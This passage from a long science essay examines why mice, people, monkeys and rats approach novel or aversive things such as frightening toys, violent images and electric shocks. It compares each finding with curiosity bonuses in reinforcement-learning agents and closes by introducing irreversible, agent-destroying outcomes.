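The two accounts explain a timid mouse's withdrawal in almost opposite ways. Akiti and colleagues propose that its fear of approaching grows over the first few visits until it passes a limit, whereas Shen and Dayan propose that its fear falls with every visit but its curiosity falls faster. Measuring fear just before each approach, for example through heart rate, might show which is right.

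The accounts also differ on whether avoidance can be permanent. In Akiti and colleagues' model, an agent that avoids the toy completely never returns to it, because it gets no new evidence and nothing renews its interest. Shen and Dayan's model fits the mice's behavior better here, because its refilling pool explains why the timid mice kept returning, though at a lower rate.

Akiti and colleagues have the better evidence about the brain because they changed behaviour by destroying particular neurons, whereas Shen and Dayan fitted a model to existing recordings. The two accounts could be partly compatible. Shen and Dayan suggest that dopamine in the tail of the striatum might set how dangerous a mouse expects a new object to be, or how bad it thinks an attack would be. If so, removing the dopamine neurons would make mice braver in Shen and Dayan's model too.

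### Pessimism or dislike of risk

Shen and Dayan could not tell whether timid mice expected more danger or disliked risk more, because either can produce the same values. In the example above, a mouse with α at 0.5 and an expected hazard of 20% values a cautious visit at 1.0 and a confident one at 0.4, and so does a mouse with α at 1 and an expected hazard of 40%. If both mice hold their beliefs equally firmly, their values stay equal as they learn, because each safe visit reduces both expected hazards by the same proportion.

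Differences in belief were enough to fit all the mice equally well with α fixed at 1. Differences in α were not enough on their own, because some mice extended their visits to three turns but never four. A lower α makes every turn look worse, but it can't single out the fourth. (Shen and Dayan report both results without showing the data.)

The fitted α was also higher for the mice that knew the toy than for the brave mice that did not. If α were a fixed part of a mouse's temperament, playing with the toy beforehand shouldn't change it. It seems more likely that some of the difference in beliefs was fitted as a difference in α.

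An experiment with a real and constant danger could separate the two explanations. If a predator noticed a mouse on 10% of its visits, both kinds of mouse would eventually learn the true figure. The pessimistic mouse would then behave like any other, but the mouse with α at 0.5 would keep acting as if the figure were 20%.

### Possible danger and experienced harm

In the model, a mouse's first cautious visit to the toy has an expected loss of 0.4 from the risk of death, but the mouse goes because the intrinsic reward is larger. This is a case of curiosity outweighing a bad prospect by the standard used for artificial agents, which sets aside the intrinsic reward when judging the prospect.

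But the mouse only expected the loss. The toy did nothing, so the worst a real mouse experienced was effort and perhaps fear. We can learn from the experiment how mice explore something that might be dangerous, but not whether they would go back to something that had hurt them.

It also can't show that mice value novelty for itself, because a mouse that hoped for food would behave the same way as one that simply liked new things. Shen and Dayan use the curiosity pool as a simple substitute for the value of information, since the toy might have turned out to be useful.

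Shen and Dayan propose testing what happens when the imagined attack becomes real. Their model predicts that a mouse would visit less often after a predator noticed it. In an earlier experiment they cite, mice received unpleasant puffs of air at some of the ports where they drank. All the mice retreated from the puffs at first, but those without dopamine neurons reaching the tail of the striatum stopped retreating and kept choosing the same ports as often as before. However, because the ports supplied water, the mice had a reason to return other than curiosity.

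## Choosing to look at violence and disgusting images

Psychologists call curiosity about death, violence or harm "morbid curiosity". Experiments on it come closer than the mouse experiments to showing someone seek an aversive outcome, although the outcome is only a picture. Someone who reads that a picture shows a severed hand, and then asks to see it, has a fair idea of how unpleasant it will be, while a mouse that approaches a new toy doesn't know whether the toy will hurt it.

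### A glimpse, then a choice

In *Choosing the negative*, Oosterwijk (2017) had students at the University of Amsterdam choose between two pictures at a time. Small versions appeared side by side for two seconds, long enough for the students to recognise what each picture showed but not make out the details. The students then pressed a key to choose one, and it filled the screen for four seconds.

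There were three kinds of unpleasant picture:

- social scenes of harm, such as wars, accidents and attacks;
- close-ups of injuries and dead bodies;
- threatening animals, such as snakes and bears.

Most of the pictures came from a database where other people had already rated them, so their unpleasantness was measured separately from the students' choices. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), the unpleasant pictures averaged below 4 and the neutral ones between 4 and 6.

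The table gives the percentage of trials on which students chose the unpleasant picture. Studies 1 and 2 had 50 participants each, and Study 3 had 73.

| Unpleasant picture | Study 1, against neutral | Study 2, against neutral | Study 3, against neutral | Study 2, against pleasant | Study 3, against pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scene of harm | 62 | 58 | 67 | 43 | 47 |
| Injury or dead body | 43 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 32 |
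| Threatening animal | 35 | 39 | – | 30 | – |

In Study 1, the neutral pictures showed things like household objects and plants, so students might have chosen the violent scenes because they contained people or more detail. Study 2 therefore paired similar pictures, such as a violent scene and a picture of people at a bus stop, or an injury and a relaxed arm. Study 3 replaced the small pictures with written descriptions. Students preferred social scenes of harm to neutral pictures in each study, though the result in Study 2 was weak. They did not prefer these scenes to pleasant pictures.

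Disgust researchers often use close-ups of injuries, and students never reliably preferred these to the alternative. In Study 1 they chose injuries 43% of the time, which was not statistically different from half, and in the later studies they chose them clearly less than half the time. But they still chose an injury on about a third of trials. Careless key-pressing is unlikely to explain this, because a student who always wanted the other picture would have to press at random on 70% of trials to reach 35%.

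People also differed widely around these averages. If every student in Study 1 had chosen injuries with the same 43% probability on each of the ten trials, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 16 percentage points. It was actually 38, with some students almost always choosing to look and others almost never doing so.

A simple novelty bonus doesn't explain the pattern. Raters found the violent social scenes and the injuries equally unpleasant, and students have presumably seen fewer severed hands than fights. An agent that added a novelty bonus to an equal penalty for unpleasantness should therefore choose injuries at least as often as social scenes. But when students in Study 1 had to choose between the two, they picked the social scene 64% of the time. Unpleasantness doesn't explain the pattern either, since raters found the animals the least unpleasant of the three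 kinds of image.

### What activity in reward circuitry can show

In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues (2020) scanned people's brains while they made similar choices. In the main analysis, 27 people read 35 descriptions of violent or harmful social scenes and 35 of pleasant ones, and chose whether to see the picture each one described. If they said no, they saw an unrecognisable blur instead. Another 27 people, the passive viewers, made no choices. Each read the same descriptions and saw the same pictures as one of the choosers.

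The choosers said yes to 81% of the unpleasant pictures and 95% of the pleasant ones. But the researchers had excluded five people who said yes too rarely. The exclusion rule suggests that those five accepted fewer than 14 of the 35 unpleasant pictures. If so, including them would lower the 81% to at most 74%.

The choosers had more activity than the passive viewers in the striatum and the inferior frontal gyrus while reading descriptions of unpleasant pictures that they went on to choose. This difference was larger for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones. A whole-brain search found the same pattern in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex. Many of these regions are also active when people expect money. The groups did not differ while they were looking at the pictures.

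The same brain regions respond to uncertainty, difficult decisions and anything striking, as well as to reward, so we can't conclude from their activity that people find it rewarding to see violence. The unpleasant descriptions were much more arousing than the pleasant ones, with average ratings of 68 and 29 out of 100.

The comparison with passive viewers adds another difficulty, because the researchers' measure can be positive even when choosers respond equally to pleasant and unpleasant descriptions. Suppose activity in the striatum is 1 in choosers for both kinds of description, and in passive viewers it is 1 for pleasant descriptions and −1 for unpleasant ones. The measure is then (1 − (−1)) − (1 − 1) = 2. Oosterwijk and colleagues found that activity in the passive viewers' striatum fell when they read unpleasant descriptions, and that this accounted for part of the result.

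The scans therefore suggest that choosing to see violence engages some of the same circuitry as choosing money, but they don't show that people enjoyed the pictures or that this activity caused the choice. Comparing accepted with refused pictures would be more informative, but people refused too few to make this possible. The experiment also used only social scenes, so it provides no evidence about pictures of injuries or other disgusting things.

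### Morbid curiosity as a trait

Some of the variation between people is stable. Scrivner (2021), in *The psychology of morbid curiosity*, developed a questionnaire of 24 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In one sample of 376 people, the average ratings for its four topics were 3.83 for the minds of dangerous people, 3.18 for paranormal danger, 3.17 for violence and 2.82 for damage to the body. When 249 people in another sample repeated the questionnaire four to six weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.85.

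Scrivner then gave 137 people a choice task like Oosterwijk's. They chose the morbid option on 46% of trials, and their questionnaire scores accounted for 53% of the variation in how often they did so. People who scored one point higher made, on average, about six more morbid choices out of 32.

That is a strong relationship for a personality questionnaire, but people completed it immediately before the task and may have tried to make their choices consistent with their answers. Some of the morbid options were also quite mild, such as an interview with an FBI profiler about his job and a photograph of a supposedly haunted building. Choosing these shows an interest in danger, but they were probably not aversive.

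### Disgust after the first second

Fear and disgust are both unpleasant, but different things cause them. *Disgust memory enhancement extends to more accurate memory* (2025) used pictures that people had rated high on one emotion and low on the other. The disgusting pictures showed injuries, death, mould and body products, and the frightening ones showed threatening animals, weapons and human attacks.

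Oosterwijk's pictures of injuries therefore belong mainly with disgust, and her pictures of animals mainly with fear, although a few showed cockroaches. Students did not prefer either kind to neutral pictures. They may have been drawn to the social scenes by the people in them rather than by the emotion the scenes caused.

The two emotions also affect where people look. *Children aged 5–13 years show adult-like disgust avoidance, but not proto-nausea* (2024) describes a task in which pictures of faeces, mucus or vomit appear next to similar but neutral ones for 12 seconds. People usually look towards the disgusting picture for about a second, then mostly avoid it, even when the pictures are repeated during the experiment. *Parents Develop Long‐Term Disgust Habituation* (2026) notes that threatening pictures don't produce the same lasting avoidance. It also reports that parents become less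 sensitive to disgust over the long term, but only after they begin weaning their children.

In Oosterwijk's task, a student who chose to see an image of an injury and regretted it after one second would count the same as one who stayed interested for all four seconds. Some students may have wanted only a glance at the images they chose.

Looking away can also make disgust last longer. *Examining disgust learning through category conditioning* (2025) found that people who had learned to associate a category of pictures with disgust kept that response after the disgusting pictures stopped. They tended to look away, which limited their chance to learn that the category was now harmless. This is another case of the hot stove effect, in which people avoid looking at something rather than avoid choosing it. The study also supports the idea that curiosity competes with the urge to look away.

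Uncertainty can make people curious enough to look at unpleasant images. Yagi et al. (2023) describe an experiment in which Hsee and Ruan offered people covered pictures of unpleasant insects. Half of the participants saw the insect's name on each picture, and the other half saw only a question mark. Participants uncovered more pictures when they didn't know which insect was underneath.

People who are easily disgusted are only slightly less curious about morbid things. In a sample of about 330 people, Scrivner found a correlation of −0.19 between morbid curiosity and sensitivity to disgust, so one accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. The correlation was about the same for curiosity about damaged bodies, where disgust should matter most.

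### Fear as entertainment

In *Playing With Fear* (2020), Marc Malmdorf Andersen and colleagues studied 110 visitors to a haunted house in Denmark, where actors played zombies and killers. *Not too scary, not too tame* (Warren, 2020) reports that the visitors wore heart-rate monitors and afterwards rated their fear and enjoyment at three places where an actor had jumped out or chased them.

Enjoyment rose with fear up to about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, then fell. We can represent this curve as

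enjoyment = m − k(fear − 6)²,

where m is the greatest possible enjoyment and k is a positive constant. For a visitor whose fear is 3, a little more fear works like a reward, but for one whose fear is 8 it works like a punishment. Enjoyment followed a similar curve for small, rapid changes in heart rate. Larger changes simply increased with fear, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear* says that large, long-lasting ones were often unpleasant.

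Moderate fear therefore doesn't count as aversive for these visitors, because they enjoyed the house more when they felt it. Those whose fear went past the point of peak enjoyment are closer to an example of choosing something aversive, but they had not chosen that amount of fear in advance. Everyone had also chosen to enter a haunted house, so the sample probably included few people who hate being frightened.

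Visitors could partly control how frightened they became. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which researchers asked some visitors to maximise their fear and others to minimise it. The first group was much more frightened, but the two groups were equally satisfied. Aarhus University's *Recreational Fear 101* suggests that each person has their own best level of fear, and mentions a study in which 32% of people liked horror only in certain contexts, such as with trusted friends.

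Fear is one of several unpleasant experiences that people come to enjoy. *Glad to be sad, and other examples of benign masochism* (Rozin, Guillot and colleagues, 2013) asked people about 29 activities that are unpleasant at first and found that substantial numbers enjoyed each one. The activities fell into eight groups: sadness, burning sensations in the mouth, fear, exhaustion, pain, strong alcoholic tastes, bitter tastes and disgust. *Crying the pain away* (Spoor and Hormes, 2022) confirmed the eight groups, so enjoying fear and enjoying disgust are at least partly separate tastes.

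Rozin and colleagues explain this enjoyment as "benign masochism". In their account, as summarised in *Notes to Paradox of Tragedy* (Gilmore, 2025), an experience first produces both negative and positive responses, and the person then enjoys having both at once, from a certain distance. The pleasure comes from knowing that the body has reacted to a threat that isn't real. If this requires reflecting on one's own reactions, it should be rare in other animals. Dogs and pigs in rural Mexico that regularly eat leftovers containing chilli don't develop a preference for it, though many people on the same diet do.

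### Four explanations

Scrivner argues that morbid curiosity lets people rehearse for danger by learning about threats without facing them. The BBC Science Focus article *Why do I love watching pimple popping videos* extends this argument to disgust. In reinforcement learning terms, the unpleasant experience is a small loss now that provides useful information. If so, we would expect people to seek out stories and pictures about threats, and to cope better with real threats afterwards.

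Scrivner's data fit the first of these predictions. After he allowed for age, sex, income and general personality, people with higher morbid curiosity were more likely to be fans of crime, horror and alien-invasion films, but not of romance or of science fiction in general. However, the morbid curiosity questionnaire itself includes statements about crime shows and violent films, which accounts for part of this result. People in Oosterwijk's studies showed little interest in threatening animals, which counts against the explanation unless people mainly want to learn about dangers from other people. None of these experiments tested whether looking helped anyone avoid harm later.

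Another explanation is that people enjoy being aroused when they feel safe. *The role of excitement and enjoyment* (2024) suggests that a frightening event raises arousal, which people enjoy if they interpret it as welcome excitement. If so, enjoyment should rise with intensity until people no longer feel safe. This may have happened in the haunted house, though Warren points out that nobody knows why enjoyment fell there. People should also look more when something reminds them that they are at a distance. Consistent with this, Dolan reports in *Psychology study reveals a fascinating fact about artwork* (2025) that people often chose distressing scenes presented as art over similar scenes that weren't presented that way, and looked at them for longer.

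Oosterwijk and Scrivner both cite the lack of correlation between students' intensity ratings and their choices as evidence against this explanation. But the test was weak because it compared each student's average rating for a category with how often that student chose it, which can't show whether students chose the more intense pictures within the category. The correlation could also be zero if choices rose with intensity up to a point and then fell.

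A third possibility is that people look because they want to close a gap between what they know and what they would like to know. If so, a partial description should attract them and a complete one should not. The covered insects and the brief glance at disgusting pictures both support this explanation. Warnings might also open a gap. *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates* (Dolan, 2025) describes a week-long study of young adults in which warnings seldom led people to avoid the material.

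But in Oosterwijk's task, students had seen as little of the neutral picture as of the violent one, so the explanation works only if violence leaves a larger gap in their knowledge. Oosterwijk suggests that social scenes raise more questions, such as what happened and how the people know each other. This would also explain why students preferred social scenes to injuries, since a close-up of an injured hand raises fewer of these questions.

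Finally, people may want to see a picture without liking it. If so, their choices should correlate with how interesting they find the pictures, but not with how pleasant they find them. Oosterwijk mostly found this pattern. The students' choices correlated with their interest ratings at between 0.30 and 0.57 in all but one comparison, but generally didn't correlate with their ratings of how negative the pictures were. However, the students rated interest after choosing, so they may have found pictures interesting because they had chosen them. They also rated how negative the pictures were, not how much they enjoyed seeing them. Experiments with electric shocks and with animals test this explanation more directly.

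Wanting without liking is compatible with the other explanations, since a gap in knowledge could make people want to look. To separate the explanations, researchers could offer people the same picture a second time. If people only wanted to close a gap, most of their interest should be gone. If they enjoyed the arousal, their interest should fade more slowly. If they were rehearsing, they should look again only when they had more to learn. Ratings of pleasure during the first viewing would show whether those who looked again had liked it.

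Company may also matter. PsyPost describes haunted-house studies in which visitors who felt more fear and enjoyment, and had more physical contact, reported feeling closer to the people they went with.

### Comparison with a reward-trained agent

People can choose to look at pictures they find unpleasant. A standard agent chooses by a single total, which doesn't show whether the picture it chose was unpleasant. A designer could keep unpleasantness and curiosity separate, as Burda and colleagues did with points and novelty, and have the agent rate pictures by unpleasantness alone. This would reproduce the gap between a person's choices and ratings, but it wouldn't show that the agent had feelings.

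People can also stop looking when they have had enough. This is easy to model by giving the agent an action for looking away. Suppose the curiosity satisfied by a disgusting picture is worth 1 in the first second and halves every second after that, while the disgust has a penalty of 0.4 per second. The agent looks for two seconds and leaves with a total of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. If it had to keep looking for 12 seconds, the total would be about 2 − 4.8 = −2.8, so it would not look at all. An agent that can stop will therefore explore things it would otherwise avoid. Shen and Dayan's mouse works in a similar way, since it leaves the toy before the danger grows too large.

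This control has limits for people. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* (2019) describes an analysis of 530 student papers about experiences with horror films. About 46% of the students reported disturbed sleep afterwards, and 75% reported anxiety. A model of this would need a penalty that continues after the agent looks away.

A picture of an injury also represents the injury. A simple agent treats a picture of lava and real lava as unrelated states, so learning about one doesn't change how it values the other. An agent with a model of the world could treat the picture as evidence about the real thing. Suppose a picture of an infected wound has a penalty of 0.2, and the agent has a 10% chance of later getting such a wound. If the picture helps it recognise the wound early, reducing the loss from 10 to 6, looking is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.2 = +0.2. If the chance of a wound is only 2%, looking is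 worth −0.12. A planner can make this calculation, but people seem to look without making it, and they also react to the picture as if some of the harm were present. A designer would have to add that reaction as a penalty for pictures.

Fear and disgust are distinct responses in people, but an agent usually has one number for everything bad. A designer could give it two penalties that change in different ways. For example, the fear penalty might shrink by 10% after each harmless encounter while the disgust penalty stayed the same. If both started at 1, ten encounters would reduce the fear penalty to 0.35 and leave the disgust penalty at 1, so a curiosity bonus of 0.5 would outweigh fear but not disgust. The agent could add the penalties together to make each choice, but it would need to store them separately because their sum doesn't show how much of it will fade.

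## Choosing electric shocks and losses: people, monkeys and rats

Looking at a picture of an injury is unpleasant but harmless. Electric shocks are a harder test of curiosity because they hurt, and researchers can find out how much people dislike a shock before offering them another.

### Alone with a button

Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (*Just think*, 2014) left students alone in a room for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them a shock. The students had already felt the shock and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would pay to avoid feeling it again.

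*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports that 42 of the 55 students would have paid something. In the room, 25 of the 55 pressed the button. Most pressed it once or twice, but one pressed it 119 times and another 190 times. HeraldNet reports that 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves. Those figures cover only 42 students, presumably the ones who would have paid.

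This comes close to the test of aversion proposed at the start, since the students put a price on the shock before they chose it. But the money was imaginary, and only 27 of the 55 students both offered to pay and rated the shock as unpleasant. (The result held among those students too.)

Wilson and colleagues think that people find it hard to entertain themselves with their thoughts, and that a shock is less unpleasant than continuing to try. If thinking is worth −2 and a shock is worth −1, the shock is the better option, so it is not aversive in the sense used here, and a student who presses the button is an ordinary reward maximiser. The students' offers to pay to avoid a shock can't rule this out, because the students made them before spending any time alone with their thoughts.

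Curiosity seems a less likely explanation, because the students already knew what the shock felt like. But in interviews afterwards, most of those who had pressed the button said they were interested in how the shock felt or what it would do to them.

### A choice of shocks

Eder and colleagues tested these explanations by giving people several buttons. They first adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful, then left the person alone for 15 minutes. One button gave this familiar shock, one a weaker shock, one a stronger shock and one a shock of random strength. In a second study, with different participants, everyone tried each button once before the 15 minutes began. A third study did the same but replaced the random button with one that gave no shock.

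| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 70 | 59 | 34 |
| Share who shocked themselves | 89% | 80% | 88% |
| Median presses, no shock | – | – | 6.5 |
| Median presses, weaker shock | 3 | 5 | 13.5 |
| Median presses, familiar shock | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Median presses, stronger shock | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Median presses, random shock | 2 | 5 | – |

Most participants across the studies gave themselves shocks of every kind, although people in the third study favoured the weaker shock over the familiar and stronger ones. Someone who only wanted to escape from thinking should have pressed the weakest button available. But participants could have been looking for the best distraction, and a button that does nothing would distract them less.

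A fourth study, by Eder and colleagues, varied what people thought about instead. One group got reminders of pleasant thoughts, another got reminders of unpleasant ones, and the rest got no help. Everyone spent six minutes with one button, which gave a shock they had already felt. Of the 91 participants, 54 shocked themselves. The groups didn't differ significantly, but with only about 30 people in each, the study could have missed a modest difference. The people with pleasant reminders rated the period as mildly pleasant, so for many of them the shock probably wasn't an escape from an unpleasant experience.

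In the two studies that recorded timing, people pressed most often in the first few minutes and less often after that. This doesn't fit boredom, which should build up as people wait. People who were more bored gave themselves more shocks in the first study, but there was no reliable relationship in the others.

A reward for novelty, or for information about the shocks, fits the timing better. The value of information in the strict sense, as a way to improve later choices, doesn't fit, because people who disliked all the shocks could avoid them by pressing nothing, without finding out which was worst.

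Eder and colleagues' other evidence for curiosity is that fewer people shocked themselves when they had tried all the buttons beforehand (47 of 59, compared with 62 of 70 in the first study). This difference is less convincing than the reported p = 0.026 suggests. That value matches a calculation that treats the first study's 88.6% as exact. Allowing for chance variation in both samples gives a one-tailed p of about 0.08.

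The median total rose from 10 shocks in the first study to 22 in the second. If people were following a count bonus for each button, trying a button once in advance should have reduced later presses of it by one. The totals varied so widely between people that the rise could be chance, but it doesn't support a fading bonus.

Curiosity therefore explains the first few presses better than the later ones. One person in the second study pressed 605 times, or about 40 times a minute. Eder and colleagues suggest that people who pressed this often were testing their limits, which would mean they were learning about themselves rather than the shock.

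### Shocks that may not come

Eder and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hsee and Ruan gave people prank pens to pass the time. Some pens always gave a shock when clicked, some never did, and others might. People clicked the uncertain pens most. They also clicked the pens that were certain to shock them, but much less often.

Neither a taste for shocks nor a dislike of them can produce this pattern alone. If people liked shocks, they should have preferred the pens that always gave one, and if they disliked them, the safe pens. A reward for resolving uncertainty can explain it. Let q be the chance of a shock, c the loss from being shocked, and b the reward for each bit of uncertainty that a click resolves. The click is then worth

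b × H(q) − c × q,

where H(q) is the entropy of the outcome. A safe pen is worth 0 and a certain shock is worth −c. If an uncertain pen has an even chance of giving a shock, it resolves one bit and is worth b − c/2. People should therefore prefer it whenever finding out is worth more than half a shock. With c at 1 and b at 0.8, the uncertain pen is worth 0.3.

The formula doesn't explain why anyone clicked a pen that was certain to shock them. They may have been bored, or curious about how the shock felt.

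The reward for uncertainty fades if each pen either always shocks or never does, because the first click shows which kind it is. If every click is a fresh random draw, the outcome stays unpredictable and the reward never fades, as with a noisy TV.

Eder and colleagues' random button didn't get extra presses, even though it was the only one whose result people couldn't predict. But it always gave a shock, so people were uncertain only about the strength. People may care more about whether a shock will come than about how strong it will be.

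People can also risk a shock out of curiosity about something else. In a brain-imaging study by Lau and colleagues (2020), cited by Eder and colleagues, people decided whether to risk electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity or hunger. Both kinds of decision involved activity in the striatum. This suggests that people weigh information somewhat as they weigh food, and the most natural explanation is that information is intrinsically rewarding. But, as with the scans of people choosing violent images, this activity alone can't establish that information was rewarding.

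### Pleasure or relief

Curiosity could make people accept a shock either because finding out is pleasant or because not knowing is unpleasant. Suppose one person gains 1 from learning an answer, and another loses 1 on each step she goes without it. With one step left, both would take a shock worth −0.5 to find out. But only the first would want to hear an intriguing question to begin with, because the second would rather not know the question exists.

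van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021), in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, looked for evidence of discomfort. They showed people a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, with an amount of money attached to each colour. The computer drew one marble, and the person won or lost that amount, between 10 and 90 cents. One group of 34 people rated how happy they were that the lottery would take place, and another group of 34 rated how curious they were about the result.

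The researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the outcome. If the outcome is x with probability p and y otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p)(x − y)². If red is worth 90 cents and blue 10 cents, a vase with ten marbles of each colour has a variance of 1,600. With 18 red marbles and two blue ones, the variance is 576.

When uncertainty rose by one standard deviation, curiosity ratings rose by about 0.35 of a standard deviation, while happiness ratings fell by only about 0.02. The fall in happiness was clear for losses but not for gains.

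This is weak evidence that curiosity is the relief of discomfort. People may have been less happy about uncertain lotteries because they disliked the risk to their money. A low rating could also mean indifference rather than discomfort, because the happiness scale ran from "not happy at all" to "very happy".

A more serious problem is that neither rating depended on whether people would see the lottery's result, even though the researchers told them this in advance. If not knowing were unpleasant, or finding out were pleasant, people should have been happier about lotteries whose results they would see. Van Lieshout and colleagues suggest that their happiness question may have been too focused on the lottery itself, in which case it didn't measure how people felt about not knowing.

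*Curiosity or savouring?* (van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021) found that people were more curious about gains than losses overall, which discomfort also doesn't explain. Uncertainty increased their curiosity by similar amounts for both. People therefore seem to want to resolve uncertainty in general and, separately, to hear good news. The second wish is easier to understand as a pleasure. Neither wish could help anyone earn more in these lotteries, so an intrinsic reward explains the curiosity better than the value of information does.

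### Exploring to avoid losses

In the lotteries, people lost the same amount whether or not they saw the result. Exploration can also avoid losses if the familiar options are bad enough.

Rothenhoefer, Stocker and Costa (2024), in *Gains and Losses Modulate Novelty-Seeking During Explore-Exploit Decisions*, trained two rhesus macaques to play for tokens, which the monkeys later exchanged for drops of juice. The monkeys started with eight tokens and chose one of three images on each turn. Depending on the image, the choice changed their total by an average of −8, −2, +2 or +4 tokens. The researchers occasionally introduced a new image whose value the monkeys had to learn.

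The monkeys were more likely to try a new image when the best familiar one was worse. This doesn't require a special interest in losses or any reward for novelty. If all four averages are equally common, a new image is worth (−8 − 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = −1 on average. A monkey that knew this would choose the new image over a familiar one worth −2, but not over one worth +2.

Rothenhoefer and colleagues also estimated how much the monkeys valued information. Their estimate fell as the monkeys collected more tokens and came closer to exchanging them, as it would for a planner with few choices left. The researchers concluded that monkeys value information over rewards, especially when trying to resolve uncertainty about losses.

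*Dissociable Effects of Curiosity and Hedonic Valence on Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 preprint on macaques playing for tokens, also reports that monkeys tried new options more often when the familiar ones would bring losses, but attributes this mainly to optimism about new options. The bonus for information was no larger for losses than for gains.

Optimism and an information bonus are easy to confuse. A monkey that expects a new image to bring 3 tokens will make the same first choice as one that expects 1 token and values the information at 2. On the last turn, when information is useless, only the optimistic monkey still prefers the new image to a familiar one worth +2. It will also lower its expectations as it sees poor results.

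The preprint's explanation seems more likely, because a fixed level of optimism is enough to increase exploration when the familiar options get worse. Optimism had a similar effect on the agent whose value estimates all started at 0.

The monkeys did dislike losing tokens. They learned faster from losses than from gains, which is a measure of aversion separate from their choices of new images. They also often chose an option and then quickly abandoned it. The preprint interprets this as a response to uncertainty and to the conflict between approaching and avoiding an option.

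*Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* (Krueger, Wilson and Cohen, 2017) compared people who were trying to win as much as possible with people who were trying to lose as little as possible. In both situations, people sometimes chose an option for the information it would give and sometimes explored at random, and each tendency was about as strong for losses as for gains. When facing losses, people also generally preferred the more uncertain option. Optimism could explain this preference without any increase in curiosity.

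A later study, which recorded single neurons in people's brains, found that people explored more to avoid losses than to seek gains, according to Neuroscience News. Neurons in the amygdala and temporal cortex changed their firing just before people explored.

These experiments show that punishment can increase exploration. But the people and monkeys were choosing between an option they knew was bad and one that might be better, so the results don't show novelty outweighing punishment.

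### Rats that return to a shock rod

In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) made rats seek out a shock by stimulating their brains. They placed each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a mild shock when the rat touched it. The rod took up about 2% of the floor, so the rats could easily avoid it.

The researchers had used a virus to make certain neurons respond to light, and had implanted optical fibres above the central amygdala, a region involved in responses to both threats and rewards. A laser switched on whenever the rat came within 2 cm of the rod. In one group, the light activated only neurons with D1 receptors, one of the types of receptor through which cells respond to dopamine. (These neurons receive dopamine signals but are not themselves the cells that release dopamine.)

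Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, explored the rod and then left it alone. They took an average of 3.2 shocks in the first 20-minute session, 1.5 in the second and 0.6 in the third. They also tried to bury the rod in bedding.

The rats with D1 stimulation took 14.8, 14.0 and 14.6 shocks over the same three sessions, even though the researchers removed any rat that reached 20. Stimulating central amygdala neurons of all types had a similar effect. Two other groups, in which the laser activated different types of neuron, avoided the rod.

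The control rats' behaviour looks like exploration, since they touched the rod a few times, learned what it did and stopped. The stimulated rats had the same chance to learn but kept touching it at the same rate. A novelty bonus would have faded over 40 shocks, and the rats had no obvious use for anything more they might have learned.

The rats don't seem to have put up with the shocks just because the laser felt good. The laser came on 2 cm from the rod, so they could have had it without touching the rod. Four of the rats also made no effort to turn on the laser when they could do so without shocks. Those four still averaged 13.8 shocks a session from the rod, compared with 17.1 for the rats that did work for the laser. The difference was not statistically significant, but four rats is a small sample.

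Nguyen and Berridge argue instead that stimulation made the rats "want" the rod without "liking" its shocks. In their account, wanting is an object's pull on behaviour, and liking is the pleasure it gives. The two usually occur together, but the brain produces them separately. The rod had become attractive, as a signal for food does, but the rats may have found its shocks as unpleasant as ever, and they often flinched when they touched it.

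The rats' behavior after the laser was turned off supports this. The D1 rats took only 2.1 shocks on the fourth day, when the laser was off, but 11.5 on the fifth, when it was back on. If they had simply learned to value the rod highly and then unlearned this on the fourth day, they should have stayed away on the fifth.

An artificial agent would behave this way if a fault added 3 to its score for touching the rod whenever the laser was on. Its learned value for touching the rod could correctly remain at −1, and it would avoid the rod as soon as the fault stopped. While the fault lasted, the agent would not be maximising its reward, because its choices would no longer follow its own estimates.

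Nguyen and Berridge go further and suggest that the shocks helped to make the rod attractive. They tested a similar rod that switched on the laser but gave no shocks, and the stimulated rats touched it no more than control rats did. However, the D1 rats touched this harmless rod about 20 times, which is more often than they touched the shock rod. The shocks seem to have cut the control rats' touches from about 25 to 2, but the D1 rats' only from about 20 to 14. The stimulation may therefore have made the shocks less of a deterrent without making them attractive. (The limit of 20 shocks also makes the comparison uncertain.)

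The rats' response to reminders of the shock is better evidence of attraction. Given a choice between two chambers for 15 minutes, the D1 rats spent 571 seconds in the one that smelled like the area around the shock rod and 329 seconds in the one that smelled like their home cage. This test had no rod, shock or laser, so the preference can't be explained by the shock deterring them less. The D1 rats also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. They crossed and then took a shock an average of 9.9 times per session, compared with 1.4 for control rats. But the researchers put a rat back behind the barrier each time it touched the rod, so rats that touched it had more chances to cross.

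Nguyen and Berridge compare their rats to the student who shocked himself 190 times. Altered wanting might explain his behavior better than curiosity, since he could hardly have expected to learn much from the last hundred shocks. But unlike the rats, he received no brain stimulation, and he may have been enjoying himself. Researchers could test these explanations by letting people press the button as often as they liked and asking them, after every few shocks, to rate the last one and say how curious they were about the next.

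## Outcomes that cannot be undone: when exploring destroys the explorer

In nearly every case so far, a bad result has done the agent limited harm. A rat that touches a shock rod can avoid it afterwards, and a simulated agent that dies usually starts the next episode with everything it has learned. The mouse model included a risk of death, but no predator ever came. If a bad result kills the agent permanently, whatever the agent learned from it is useless because the agent has no later choices to improve.

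Much of the research on reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and proves that an agent with a very broad guarantee of success will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

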